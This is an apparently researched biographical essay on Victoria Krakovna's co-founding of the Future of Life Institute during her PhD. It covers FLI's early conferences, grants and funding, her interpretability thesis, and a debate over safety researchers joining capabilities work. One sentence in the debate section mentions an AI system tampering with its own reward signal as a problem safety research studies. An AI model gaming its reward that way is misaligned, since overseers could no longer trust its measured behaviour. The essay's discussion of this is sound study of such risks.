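# Founding an organisation during a PhD: Victoria Krakovna and the Future of Life Institute

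## How a statistics student came to co-found the Future of Life Institute

Victoria Krakovna is an AI safety researcher and one of the five founders of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. She helped to start it in 2014, partway through a PhD in statistics at Harvard, and joined the safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, after finishing the degree. Her co-founders were the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, the physicist Anthony Aguirre of the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Meia Chita-Tegmark, whose background was in the social sciences. FLI had no paid staff in 2014. Many people now know it for its open letter of March 2023, which called for a pause on training AI systems larger than GPT-4. FLI's *Our history* includes the letter. Krakovna's case is relevant to PhD students interested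 in AI risk, who still have to choose whether to spend part of the degree building up a field as well as doing research.

An existential risk, or "x-risk", is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. AI safety is research on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, including by pursuing goals nobody intended. Field-building is work other than research that enlarges or strengthens a research field, such as running events, giving grants, recruiting and teaching. In a podcast interview with Filan (2025), Aguirre said FLI has fellowships for PhD students because of the need to "field-build in technical AI safety".

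### A small field

Few people worked on existential risk for a living in early 2014, when Krakovna was in the third year of her PhD. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in California, concentrated on AI. *Timeline of AI safety* reports that it had recently dropped its old name, the Singularity Institute, and sold the "Singularity" brand. In 2013 it narrowed its mission to technical research. Even in January 2017 it had only six research fellows, according to *Case Studies Highlighting CFAR's Impact on Existential Risk* (CFAR, 2017). CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, is a non-profit that teaches reasoning techniques in workshops, and Krakovna was among its earliest participants.

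The philosopher Nick Bostrom ran the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford that started in 2005 with a small part of a very large gift to the university. In the profile *The misfit prodigy*, Bostrom remembered it as "a little space" for working full-time on big-picture questions. Tallinn had also co-founded a newer research centre, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, England. None of the three organisations was near Boston.

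AI safety was also only beginning to become respectable. *Timeline of AI safety* dates the start of its "mainstreaming" to 2013. Before that, Tallinn and the investor Peter Thiel were key funders of the work, which had close connections with transhumanism, the movement to overcome human biological limits through technology. A student who took up AI safety in 2011 or 2012 was joining something closer to a subculture than an academic field.

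### From a workshop to a group house

In *Victoria Krakovna*, a question-and-answer profile from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), Krakovna describes undergraduate studies that mixed mathematics, statistics and computer science, followed by a PhD on the border of statistics and machine learning. During graduate school she got involved in the rationality community, a network of people around the website LessWrong and its local meetups, where members were discussing AI risk early on. She became convinced that the long-term future and AI safety mattered, which she says "also led to co-founding FLI". Nothing in her account suggests that her department or coursework led her to AI safety or to founding the institute.

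Before 2011, Krakovna had not thought much about AI safety and knew the rationality community mainly from reading online. In the summer of 2011 she attended a workshop of the kind that CFAR later ran regularly. She moved to Boston for her PhD that autumn, looked up some of the locals she had met at the workshop, and soon became a regular in their group. Conversations with them helped lead her to take AI risk more seriously. These dates come from CFAR.

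Boston's rationalists had been holding monthly meetups since at least 2010. In 2013 several of them, including Krakovna, set up a group house called Citadel, modelled on similar houses in California and New York. Residents practised rationality techniques, hosted visitors and argued about which problems facing humanity mattered most. Many of them cared a great deal about existential risk. Krakovna first met Tallinn and Tegmark when they visited the house in the autumn of 2013, less than a year before the three became co-founders of the Future of Life Institute.

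CFAR compiled this story to show its own influence, and asked its alumni to guess how their lives would have gone without it. Krakovna guessed that she would have been less likely to become heavily involved in the Boston community without the contacts from the workshop, and less likely to be working on AI safety without that community. She also guessed that without the rationality community's inspiration and support, FLI probably would not have come into being in the form it took, though some of the founders would most likely have tried some project to reduce existential risk. She made these guesses years afterwards, for an organisation with an interest in the answer. The sequence of events is more reliable, and it fits what she says in her FLI profile. It also shows that she met her famous co-founders through a shared house and a circle of friends rather than an academic network.

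### Five founders

Three of the other four founders, Tallinn, Tegmark and Aguirre, had worked together on a 2011 conference of the Foundational Questions Institute. CFAR reports that by 2013 they and Chita-Tegmark wanted to do more about existential risk but had no clear idea of what to build. Tallinn and the Tegmarks (Max and Meia are married) went to a CFAR workshop in March 2013 and got to know the Boston group that autumn. Meeting so many people who were passionate about the subject helped them settle on an organisation in which idealistic volunteers would contribute ideas and act on them. Tegmark told CFAR that meeting these people had given him confidence that the founders could succeed.

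A reader who had evidently been at MIRI later recalled that the Tegmarks had visited during Max's tour for his book *Our Mathematical Universe*, and that Max had said he was thinking of giving more of his time to existential risk and asked how he could help. The reader could not remember the answer, only that it was much more modest than asking him to start an organisation.

In her June 2014 announcement of FLI, Krakovna wrote that Tegmark had "spearheaded" it and credited him with assembling the advisory board, whose members included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the geneticist George Church, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the actors Alan Alda and Morgan Freeman. When a reader asked how FLI had recruited the actors, she replied that both cared about science and the future and that Tegmark already had connections with them. Another reader asked why Freeman was on a *scientific*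 advisory board, and she answered that he was an experienced science communicator who could advise on outreach.

Tallinn brought money and standing in the field. Krakovna thanked him and Matt Wage, a private donor, for the seed funding, but gave no figure. Aguirre, the second physicist, brought his own network and an interest in forecasting. He started Metaculus, a website where people make and score predictions, at the same time as FLI and partly to serve it. He reasoned that anyone who hopes to steer the future needs some idea of what is likely to happen. He told Filan that he "didn't know what [he] was getting into".

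Chita-Tegmark was less sure of her place. In the Future of Life Institute's *Meia Chita-Tegmark*, she credits her husband with inspiring her enthusiasm for activism and says it took her a while to work out what she could contribute. She was the only founder with a background in the social sciences, and only later came to see that as an important perspective.

The senior founders, who included a Skype millionaire, had the idea for the institute, as well as the money and the well-known names. Krakovna connected them with the volunteers who would do the work. She had been part of the volunteers' community for two years before the senior founders arrived, lived in the house that served as its hub, and took charge of coordinating the volunteers.

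The other founders' accounts are compatible with this, though each is partial. In the Filan interview, Aguirre says that he, Tegmark and "a few others" began thinking about transformative technologies and decided to start a non-profit. AI was then just beginning to work a little, and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, seemed clearly decades away. He remembers the topic as "pleasantly abstract". Tegmark told the story in "The Tale of the FLI Team", the epilogue to his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. SuperSummary's study guide to the book condenses his account to an institute that he co-founded with his wife and "a Harvard student", Krakovna. The guide leaves out Tallinn and Aguirre, but because someone else wrote the summary, this is weak evidence of how Tegmark divided the credit. The guide is still evidence, independent of Krakovna's own writing,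 that Tegmark's story included her among the founders.

### The launch at MIT, and two founding dates

FLI held its launch event, "The Future of Technology: Benefits and Risks", in an MIT auditorium on 24 May 2014. Alda moderated. Tegmark (2014), in *FLI launch event @ MIT*, listed the panellists and their subjects: Church on synthetic biology, the geneticist Ting Wu on personal genetics, the economist Andrew McAfee on the wealth and inequality that new machines might bring, the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek on near-term AI and autonomous weapons, and Tallinn, the only founder on the panel, on long-term AI.

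The programme was broad for an organisation that people now associate almost entirely with AI, and so was the mission statement. CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014) reproduced the statement a week after the event. It said FLI would support research and initiatives for "safeguarding life" and develop optimistic visions of the future, but did not mention AI by name. Aguirre says the concentration on AI came later.

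Sources disagree about when FLI began. CFAR gives March 2014, while FLI's own *Our history* puts both the founding and the launch event in May 2014. Krakovna's announcement also used May, and Chita-Tegmark (2015), in *Happy Birthday, FLI!*, counted the first year from the launch. But FLI must have existed in some form before the launch on 24 May, because an earlier notice from the Future of Humanity Institute already described several of the speakers as board members. One version of the Future of Life Institute's *About us* links the founding to a "first informal gathering of board members and volunteers", which probably explains the disagreement. If that gathering took place in March, as I infer, both dates are right, with March marking the private beginning and May the public launch.

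### A hub for outreach, and an objection

Krakovna announced FLI to the rationality community on 14 June 2014, according to *Future of Life Institute*, LessWrong's index of posts on the subject. She wrote that the idea was to create a hub on the US East Coast for people who cared about existential risk. Planned projects ranged from improving Wikipedia's coverage of the topic to bringing AI researchers together to develop safety guidelines and make AI safety more mainstream.

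Readers first asked how FLI would differ from MIRI, FHI and CSER, which she had called its sister organisations. She described a division of labour. MIRI had said in its strategic plan for mid-2014 that it was leaving public outreach and strategic research to the other three. FHI and CSER did more research than FLI intended to. FLI would do more outreach because it had a strong base of volunteers and good academic connections, and its location let it involve Harvard and MIT researchers directly in its discussions and decisions. In the terms above, she was describing a field-building organisation that made use of where its founders happened to live.

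The same reader still objected that if FLI did no research of its own, it would be promoting the other groups' conclusions, and suggested that those conclusions were worth questioning. The reader thought that four such closely connected organisations ought to have some debate between them. Krakovna asked what kind of questions the reader would expect them to disagree about. The reader did not know, but thought it unlikely that intelligent people who looked at AI risk afresh would all reach the same conclusions as MIRI. The reader then asked whether FLI would work with people who disagreed with MIRI on something significant. The exchange ended without a reply from Krakovna.

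The question was fair because Tallinn was a founder of two of the four organisations and an important early funder of the field, and Krakovna said that FLI touched base with the others often. People in that position can easily mistake agreement among friends for independent confirmation. One possible answer is that FLI planned to meet AI researchers from universities and companies. They had no loyalty to MIRI's views, so a meeting would expose those views to criticism even if nobody at FLI set out to criticise them. Aguirre similarly describes FLI's early role as bringing together academics, companies and non-profits "before any of them were talking to each other". But Krakovna had said the project aimed to make AI safety more mainstream, which assumes that the concern is sound. The planned meetings could test particular claims about AI risk, but FLI was not setting out to test whether the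 risk deserved the attention.

Another reader thought that MIRI had chosen a narrow path and that FLI might pursue others alongside it. She was more open to this suggestion, replying that FLI was young and trying not to narrow its scope too early, and that it was also interested in strategic research that might complement MIRI's technical work. A third reader pointed out that the "Get Involved" page on FLI's website mentioned only donations, and she had it changed to ask for volunteers too.

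## Running a volunteer organisation alongside the degree

In its first year, FLI mostly held meetings where volunteers discussed current projects and proposed new ones. Smaller groups met separately to work on particular projects. The volunteers were local scientists, researchers and people from the rationality community. Advisory board members who lived near Boston also attended, while other members and a few volunteers helped remotely. Anyone could send suggestions for projects, talks, collaborations or research questions to what Krakovna called an "idea bank", though she warned that FLI could work on only a fraction of them.

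The Future of Life Institute now writes on its website that volunteers ran it at first, "coordinated by co-founder Victoria Krakovna", but does not describe the job. Her posts from 2014 show some of what she did. She was the contact for people around Boston who wanted to help, gathered ideas, and answered strangers' questions in public. The founders and volunteers must also have done the ordinary office work of a non-profit, though how they divided it is unclear.

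The group was probably small. The Future of Life Institute's *Past Volunteers* lists eleven people, among them Jesse Galef, who wrote the newsletter, and Janos Kramar, who helped organise FLI's first conference. The list leaves out at least one person whom FLI called a volunteer in 2015.

FLI's output in its first months was modest. In *November 2014 Newsletter*, Galef (2014) announced the winners of an essay contest that FLI had run with the Foundational Questions Institute, and mentioned a Harvard talk by Martin Rees, a member of FLI's advisory board. Most of the issue was links to other people's news. It did not mention the conference that FLI would hold five weeks later, because FLI was keeping it private.

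### The Puerto Rico conference and the open letter

The conference "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges" took place in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. In FLI's review of the year, Conn (2015) put attendance at about 80, including AI researchers, industry leaders and experts in economics, law and ethics. A typical session lasted three hours, with a few 20-minute talks and then a panel. The topics were the economic effects of AI, how and when human-level AI might arrive, the law and ethics of autonomous systems, and whether an "intelligence explosion", or runaway growth in machine intelligence, was science or fiction. After lunch on the two full days, participants had more than two hours of free time and small-group discussions on the beach.

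FLI let in no journalists, and participants agreed not to share one another's statements without permission. *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a notice for LessWrong readers, called it unusual that the organisers had not made the event public until it was over. The secrecy was meant to let researchers from competing companies speak candidly about a subject many of their colleagues still found eccentric.

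The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) credits a scientific committee of eleven and seven local organisers. The committee included Russell, Google's director of research Peter Norvig, Tegmark and all three founders of DeepMind, where Krakovna would later work. Krakovna was a local organiser, along with Tegmark, Aguirre, Chita-Tegmark, Kramar, Richard Mallah and Susan Young. The programme does not name her as a speaker or panellist. Her documented role was therefore organising the event, and the senior researchers on the committee presumably had more say over its content.

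The conference produced an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and a longer document that set out research priorities. According to Conn, few AI researchers had been thinking about safety beforehand, and "essentially everyone" at the conference had signed the letter by the end. Thousands of others signed later. Conn does not say who drafted the letter, so we can infer little from it about Krakovna's contribution.

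Conn was writing for FLI, in a review meant to celebrate the year, and people who accept an invitation to such a conference are more likely than most to sign. But others in the field also thought the event mattered. In *2015 in review*, an account of MIRI's year, Malo (2016) attributed the growing interest in AI safety to the conference and to the response to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. MIRI took that interest as a sign that it could expand its research team faster. MIRI is a sister organisation of FLI, however, and Malo gave the conference only part of the credit.

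### Musk's donation and the first grants

Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX and Tesla, spoke in the session on the intelligence explosion. At the end of the conference he announced a $10 million donation to FLI for a programme of AI safety research grants. FLI was less than a year old and volunteers did most of its work, but it now had to run a worldwide grant competition.

FLI received nearly 300 grant applications. Galef (2015), in *April 2015 Newsletter*, reported that expert reviewers had gone through them and FLI had asked roughly a quarter of the applicants for full proposals, due on 17 May. On 1 July FLI announced awards totalling $7 million to 37 research teams, about one applicant in eight, with an average award of roughly $190,000. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that had sent people to Puerto Rico, helped to evaluate the proposals and added $1,186,000 so that FLI could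 fund more of the good ones.

Krakovna's documented part in the grant programme came after the winners were chosen, when she organised two dinners in the San Francisco Bay Area where grant recipients met other machine-learning researchers to discuss promising directions. Russell took questions at one of them. Neither Galef nor Conn mentions her in connection with choosing the winners, and Tegmark presented the programme at a funding workshop.

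Conn records a good deal of other work by Krakovna in 2015:

- With Aguirre, she organised a dinner on biotechnology that drew many of the Bay Area's synthetic biologists.
- She and Aguirre both spoke at a July conference of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.
- In December she helped Mallah and Conn to organise a symposium on the social effects of machine learning at NIPS, a major conference in her own field. A couple of days later she attended another conference in Toronto.
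- She gave interviews to *Popular Science*, *Boston Magazine* and two other outlets.

Other people represented FLI's larger campaigns in public that year. Russell and the computer scientist Toby Walsh presented an open letter in Buenos Aires calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, and Mallah gathered more signatures for it in Berlin. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson led a letter on AI and the economy. Tegmark gave most of the broadcast interviews. Krakovna's own events were mostly smaller gatherings of researchers, often in machine learning. This work was largely field-building, and it kept her in contact with people working on problems close to her own.

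FLI also continued to hold open-ended meetings, now with more specialists. On 4 April 2015 it held a large brainstorming session on the risks of biotechnology with Church, experts from Harvard's Wyss Institute and members of the Cambridge Working Group. The participants decided that FLI could contribute in this area, and FLI endorsed the Working Group's statement on the creation of potential pandemic pathogens.

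### From volunteers to staff

By April 2015 FLI had started a news site with articles by researchers, journalists and its own volunteers. FLI's archive lists six posts under Krakovna's name between 16 April and 1 June that year, then none until the end of February 2016. In October FLI relaunched the site to cover biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change as well as AI.

Between her early posts and that relaunch, FLI had begun to need more work than its volunteers could do. When Krakovna advertised two jobs to LessWrong readers in 2015, she called FLI "mostly" volunteer-run, no longer entirely so. The first job was for a project coordinator, preferably near Boston, to help the core team with everything from events to media outreach. The second was for an editor to run the news site, with money to commission articles and improve the site, and access to FLI's network of experts. The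 editor could live anywhere. One reader replied that he probably could not take such a job because he was still a student, as Krakovna was, but he offered to volunteer.

FLI described the coordinator's work in more detail in another notice, with Aguirre as the contact. It may belong to a different round of hiring, so it is a guide to the kind of work that passed to paid staff and not an exact record of what changed hands in 2015. The tasks were:

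- scheduling calls and keeping FLI's online documents in order
- answering general enquiries and thanking donors
- arranging catering and logistics for events, and writing to the people attending
- drawing up budgets, processing reimbursements and helping with taxes
- coordinating and overseeing volunteers
- looking after parts of the website and the YouTube account.

Coordinating volunteers, the role for which FLI now credits Krakovna, had become one duty in a paid administrator's job description. That description is the best available clue to the unpaid work the founders and volunteers had been doing, since someone must have handled tasks such as booking caterers before FLI could pay a coordinator. It is unclear how much of this work Krakovna did herself.

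Krakovna stayed on after the staff arrived. The Future of Life Institute's 2016 end-of-year podcast presented eight people as its "founders and core team": Krakovna, Aguirre, Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark, along with Mallah, Conn, Lucas Perry and David Stanley.

### A funder's assessment

Early in this transition, Open Philanthropy recommended a further $100,000, this time for FLI's general support. Its published explanation is the most useful outside assessment of FLI from these years, although FLI staff reviewed it before publication and Open Philanthropy had already funded the 2015 grants.

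Open Philanthropy based its case for the grant mainly on the Puerto Rico conference. It thought that FLI had organised the conference well, had attracted prominent people with no previous record of interest in AI safety, and seemed to have led many of them to take the subject more seriously. FLI had shown "a combination of network, ability to execute, and values" that impressed the funder. This praise was for the whole team, but Krakovna's documented role in the conference was in its execution.

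Krakovna was a student when she helped to start FLI without pay. Two years later, FLI's plans for 2016 came to at least $420,000. They included about $150,000 for a two-person communications staff, at least $150,000 for a second AI safety conference, about $100,000 for a campaign against investment in nuclear weapons, and $20,000 for travel to AI conferences. The nuclear budget included $45,000 to pay part-time student organisers at universities.

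Open Philanthropy doubted that FLI could achieve as much outside AI, because FLI was good at bringing attention and credibility to a neglected risk, and other areas might need something else. It did not think FLI's public writing so far was likely to improve press coverage, though it acknowledged that the work was at an early stage. It expected the nuclear campaign to change little, because it saw only a weak link between persuading universities to sell their shares and changing nuclear policy. It also thought FLI might struggle to recruit staff for a larger campaign if this one succeeded.

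The funder also thought it fairly likely that FLI could raise most or all of the money elsewhere. So the grant was partly a cheap way to find out whether FLI could do good work on other subjects. The doubts about the news site seem reasonable to me, because hiring an editor alone was unlikely to make a leading source of news out of a site that volunteers had started in their spare time.

### Asilomar

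The second conference, planned for 2016, took place on 3–8 January 2017. FLI brought AI researchers together with specialists in economics, law, ethics and philosophy for five days of discussion about beneficial AI. The conference produced the Asilomar AI Principles, an early set of principles for governing AI, which the State of California endorsed in August 2018. In its timeline, FLI credits the event to the institute as a whole and names no individual organisers. Krakovna was on the core team a few weeks earlier, so she was probably involved, but the evidence is weaker than for the Puerto Rico conference, where she was one of the organisers.

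### FLI in 2026

FLI is now a large professional organisation. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22 staff, including Mallah, one of the local organisers in Puerto Rico. In a more recent description of itself, added beneath Galef's *AI Conference* (2015), FLI says it has more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) spent $46.2 million in 2025, up from $17.4 million in 2024, according to its *Finances*. Of the 2025 total, $26.7 million went to other charities as grants. FLI's largest donor by far is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who gave cryptocurrency worth $665.8 million in 2021, according to InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*. FLI's audited *Financial Statements* show that a single donor provided 99% of its income in 2025. That donor was evidently the Lightcone Foundation, a related non-profit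 with Aguirre on its board, which gave $45.2 million. The money probably came from Buterin's gift, since FLI says it draws on endowment funds and did little fundraising that year. FLI refuses donations from governments, large technology companies and companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, including Musk's SpaceXAI.

FLI divides its work into policy and research, communications, grant-making, and a "Futures" programme on the good outcomes technology might bring. Its recent projects include the summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, which grades AI companies, and the Pro-Human Assembly, a one-day gathering in Washington that it describes as a meeting of leaders and advocates. FLI's tone has hardened since Puerto Rico, where company founders sat on the organising committee. On 18 November 2026 it published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive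 self-improvement*, about the pursuit of AI that can build itself. *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration*, which FLI published three days later, argued for taking the issue of autonomous weapons to another forum.

The part of FLI's work most relevant to PhD students is the Vitalik Buterin fellowships in AI existential safety. They pay full tuition, a stipend and research costs for the length of the degree, and put fellows in touch with one another and with established researchers. Few are awarded, and the 2024 class had two new PhD fellows and two postdoctoral ones. Remote First Jobs, a job board, also mentions fellowships in US–China AI governance. *An appraisal of the Future of Life Institute*, by a researcher who had made contacts through FLI's academic network, credits the Buterin fellowships with making the academic route into AI safety clearer. FLI offered students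 nothing like this in 2014. The fellowships now fund students' research, while paid staff do the organising that Krakovna and the other volunteers once did.

Krakovna remains on the board, which still consists of the five founders and is responsible for keeping FLI's positions in line with its mission. FLI also lists her as a research scientist at DeepMind. This is awkward because Google DeepMind was one of the six companies graded in the first AI Safety Index and competes with other companies that FLI criticises. An independent panel did the grading, and a conflict-of-interest policy covers every director. In its public account of that policy, FLI explains Tallinn's position as a past donor but does not discuss Krakovna's job.

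## The thesis and the move to DeepMind

In her Future of Life Institute profile, Krakovna says that organising FLI's events was a great opportunity to meet AI researchers and get a sense of the latest progress, and that this steered her thesis "towards machine learning". She ended up working on interpretability, making it possible for people to understand how a statistical or machine-learning model reaches its outputs.

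The dates support part of her account. In June 2015, five months after the Puerto Rico conference, she and the Harvard statistician Jun Liu posted a paper with "interpretable" already in its title. It presented a new method, with software and tests on 31 data sets. That is a lot of work for five months, so she had probably started before the conference, and perhaps before FLI existed. Her turn to neural networks fits better. Her first paper on them came out in June 2016, and in her thesis she thanks Harvard's machine-learning lab for welcoming her to the computer science department "in my last year", which was after the conference.

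FLI was one of several influences. She also did an internship at Google, and neural networks were taking over machine learning anyway. She had an older reason to move, too. Early in 2016 she wrote that she had some regrets about choosing statistics over computer science for her PhD. She had made that choice partly because she worried that working on AI would speed up its capabilities relative to safety. This is a little hard to reconcile with CFAR's account, in which she had not thought much about AI safety before 2011, the year she started the degree. Perhaps what she had read online was enough to deter her.

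### Forests of features

Krakovna's thesis, *Building Interpretable Models* (2016), brings together three projects with three different collaborators. In the introduction, she argues for interpretability mostly on practical grounds, because doctors want to know why a system reached a diagnosis and new European rules promised people an explanation of automated decisions. She mentions AI safety briefly, writing that avoiding accidents will be a crucial challenge as systems become more autonomous and powerful, but she does not mention existential risk.

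The project with Liu is about classification, for instance predicting from a patient's test results whether the patient has heart disease. A simple method called Naive Bayes treats each test result, or "feature", as independent of the others once the diagnosis is known:

P(diagnosis | features) ∝ P(diagnosis) × P(feature 1 | diagnosis) × P(feature 2 | diagnosis) × …

This often works well, but it ignores interactions between features. At the other extreme, a model that lets any feature depend on any others is very hard to compute and to read. *Interpretable Selection and Visualization of Features and Interactions Using Bayesian Forests* (Krakovna, Du and Liu, 2015) proposed a compromise that sorts the features into a "signal" group, related to the diagnosis, and a "noise" group, unrelated to it. Within each group, a feature may depend directly on at most one other feature, so the links form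 a set of small trees, a "forest". The noise features get trees too, because otherwise the method could mistake noise features that are merely correlated with each other for signal.

The method samples thousands of forests by making random changes, such as moving a tree to the other group or attaching a branch elsewhere, and averages their predictions. Before the data are taken into account, it gives simpler forests a much higher probability. With the 13 features of the heart-disease data, each extra link between two signal features makes a forest 169 times less probable.

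The output is a picture in which darker features matter more and thicker lines mark stronger interactions. On the heart-disease data, it showed three groups of features that jointly affected the prediction: sex with thalassaemia (a blood disorder), chest pain with angina, and maximum heart rate with two measurements from the electrocardiogram. The accuracy was 82.4%, against 84.4% for the best of nine other methods. Results on other data sets varied more. The method classified one small artificial data set perfectly, but its accuracy was only 63.4% on a hard data set with 500 features, where an ordinary decision tree reached 78.2%. Krakovna and colleagues called the overall performance competitive, which seems fair. A user who wanted the picture would often have lost little accuracy by using this method.

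Krakovna acknowledged in the thesis that practitioners might not adopt a new method just because it was easier to understand, so her other two projects started from existing models. During the Google internship, she and Moshe Looks simplified the standard way of learning sum-product networks, a type of probability model that was already fairly transparent. Their version could handle missing data, and on the slowest benchmark it took about two minutes instead of eight hours. It did much worse than the original on one data set of advertisements.

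### A neural network with a simpler partner

For the last project, Krakovna worked with Finale Doshi-Velez, a Harvard computer scientist who became her second thesis adviser. They studied recurrent neural networks, then the leading models for speech recognition and translation. A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time and summarises what it has processed so far in a list of numbers called its hidden state. Training shapes these numbers to help prediction, and usually nobody can tell what any one of them stands for. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez used a common type called an LSTM (long short-term memory), designed to keep track of items far apart in a sequence.

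A hidden Markov model (HMM) is older and much simpler. It assumes that the process behind the sequence is always in one of a few states, here 10 or 20. Each state has fixed probabilities of leading to each of the others and of producing each character. To predict the next character, the model takes its current probabilities for the states and adds up every route to that character:

P(next character) = Σᵢ Σⱼ P(now in state i) × P(i leads to j) × P(j produces the character)

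A person can read all these probabilities from two tables. But the model stores only its current state, so it predicts poorly.

*Increasing the Interpretability of Recurrent Neural Networks Using Hidden Markov Models* (Krakovna and Doshi-Velez, 2016) describes several ways to combine a hidden Markov model (HMM) with an LSTM, a type of recurrent neural network. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez first tried fitting an HMM to the hidden states of a trained LSTM, as a rough map of what the network was doing. This predicted text worse than an HMM trained on the text itself. Their main design, the "hybrid", trains an HMM on the text first. At each character, the HMM's state probabilities go into the final prediction step alongside the output of a small LSTM, and training then adjusts the LSTM to fill the gaps in the HMM's predictions. They hoped that a network with less to do could be smaller and easier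 to interpret. They also trained both parts together, which was about ten times slower and seemed to help mainly on the smallest data set.

They tested the models on one million characters of Shakespeare, five million characters of source code from the Linux operating system, and five million from the Penn Tree Bank, a standard collection of English text. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to the correct next character, so scores closer to zero are better. "Dimensions" are the numbers in the LSTM's hidden state, and the hybrids in this table all have a 10-state HMM.

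| Text | HMM alone | LSTM, 5 dimensions | Hybrid, 5 dimensions | LSTM, 20 dimensions | Hybrid, 20 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux code | −2.76 | −2.54 | −2.33 | −1.88 | −1.87 |
| Shakespeare | −2.69 | −2.41 | −2.30 | −2.03 | −2.05 |
| Penn Tree Bank | −2.43 | −2.22 | −2.14 | −1.72 | −1.72 |

On the Linux code, adding the HMM to the smallest LSTM raised the typical probability of the correct character from about 8% to nearly 10%. With 20 dimensions the advantage almost disappeared, and on Shakespeare the hybrid was slightly worse than the plain LSTM. The small comparison was also unfair, because the hybrid had 2,215 adjustable parameters on the Linux code and the LSTM had 1,215. According to the thesis, hybrids and LSTMs with the same number of parameters perform about equally well.

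To see what the models had learned, Krakovna and Doshi-Velez coloured the text according to the states of the HMM and LSTM parts. On the Linux code, the HMM separated comments and indentation from other spaces, and one of its states picked out punctuation and brackets. The LSTM distinguished opening brackets from closing ones. On Shakespeare, both parts learned to recognise spaces and punctuation, although the LSTM missed commas, and only the HMM picked up some of the vowels. So the two parts divided the work to some extent, and a reader could see roughly how.

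They also fitted decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions about the preceding characters, to individual numbers in the LSTM's hidden state. Some of these numbers mostly tracked one thing, such as the symbols that mark comments in code. Krakovna had hoped that the hybrid's trees would be smaller than a plain LSTM's, which would mean the hybrid's network was simpler, but she reports in the thesis that they were not. This weakens the case for the hybrid considerably, because it mainly made the HMM easier to read, and the HMM was already readable. The project also did not test whether a programmer or a doctor could use the coloured text to catch a mistake.

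Medicine was one of the main reasons for the work, and in a revised version of the paper that November, Krakovna and Doshi-Velez added a test on recordings from intensive-care patients, in which the models had to detect heartbeats from six signals. For a single patient, a 5-dimensional hybrid did as well as a 10-dimensional LSTM, but on a set of 20 patients the hybrid brought no benefit. In the thesis, which used a somewhat different set-up, the best plain LSTM beat every hybrid for each of three patients with uneven heartbeats. Krakovna suggested that this might be because the HMM treated the vital signs as unrelated within each state. She called the results for the hybrids "promising" and "preliminary".

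### Finishing the degree and choosing a job

*Krakovna, Viktoriya*, her entry in Harvard's DASH archive, dates the thesis 13 September 2016, five years after she moved to Boston. Five years is typical for an American PhD, so FLI does not seem to have delayed her much, although she might have published more without it. She thanked her FLI colleagues for encouragement and advice, and for making graduate school "more interesting and rewarding". She thanked her housemates at Citadel for helping to debug her code, and her husband, Janos Kramar, another of FLI's early volunteers, for proofreading all her work.

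After her PhD she joined DeepMind's safety team, most likely around the start of 2017. The revised paper of November 2016 still gave her Harvard address, but researchers often list the address of the place where they did the work, so she may already have moved by then.

Krakovna could plausibly have worked full-time at FLI, which she had co-founded and which had been hiring since 2015. But she has compared DeepMind with a university post, not with FLI, when explaining what she likes about it. She can work on important problems with colleagues who care about the future, and she does not have to teach or apply for grants. She also values seeing AI progress from the inside because it informs work on safety, and this would have been harder at FLI. Her FLI work may have helped her to get the job, as DeepMind's three founders sat on the scientific committee of the conference she helped to organise.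 But she also had strong qualifications, with a new PhD in interpretability and a silver medal from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and there is no public record of how much these or her FLI work counted.

Krakovna is trying to solve problems with general AI before it exists, so she expects many of her assumptions to turn out wrong. "What I'm doing could be very important or it could be absolutely useless," she said in the FLI profile. She sometimes envies AI researchers whose problems are more tangible.

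### Should people worried about AI help to build it?

Her 2016 post about her choice of degree gives a better idea of why she might have preferred research to running an organisation. She wrote it for people interested in AI research who feared they would speed up AI's capabilities. She thought this fear was mistaken, because one more researcher adds very little when so many people are already trying to advance AI, while experts who worry about safety are scarce and valuable.

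Her main argument was that a respected researcher who spoke up about long-term risk could change colleagues' minds. Many people dismissed the risk because so few AI experts seemed worried about it, but some experts were worried and kept quiet to protect their reputations. As more of them spoke up, doing so would harm each one's reputation less. She also thought that working on AI teaches people things they need to know for safety research, such as how a system might tamper with its own reward signal. Jobs and grants for safety work were also starting to appear, some of them through FLI.

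Readers doubted that influence from inside would work so smoothly. One suspected that people absorbed in a profession gradually stop trying to persuade their colleagues. Another doubted that bosses about to become billionaires from a project would listen to an employee who asked for six more months to design safeguards.

Andrew Critch, a researcher who had worked at MIRI and Berkeley, later raised a different objection to sending people who care about safety into capabilities research, which makes AI more powerful. He worried mainly that they would feel pressure to convince themselves and others that their ordinary AI work was relevant to safety. Companies could then fill up with concerned people and create the false impression that somebody was dealing with the problem. He was less worried that these people would speed up capabilities research, so his objection did not address Krakovna's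 main calculation. He made an exception for very junior researchers who use general AI research to build skills, as long as they treat it as training and do not pretend it is already safety work.

One reader replied that the line between the two kinds of research is less clear than Critch made it sound. For instance, teaching AI systems to learn from fewer examples looks like capabilities research, but a system that has to learn human values may well need that ability.

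Critch's objection seems to me the stronger of the two concerns, because Krakovna's argument depends on people staying worried and outspoken for years, and he describes how they could stop without noticing. It applies less to Krakovna herself, who joined a safety team. Her interpretability research is a better test of it. She told a reader in 2016 that understanding neural networks seemed important if they became part of advanced AI. They did, but the results from her particular hybrid give little reason to think it was useful for safety. As training for a safety job, the project would easily pass Critch's test.

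### Field-building from inside a laboratory

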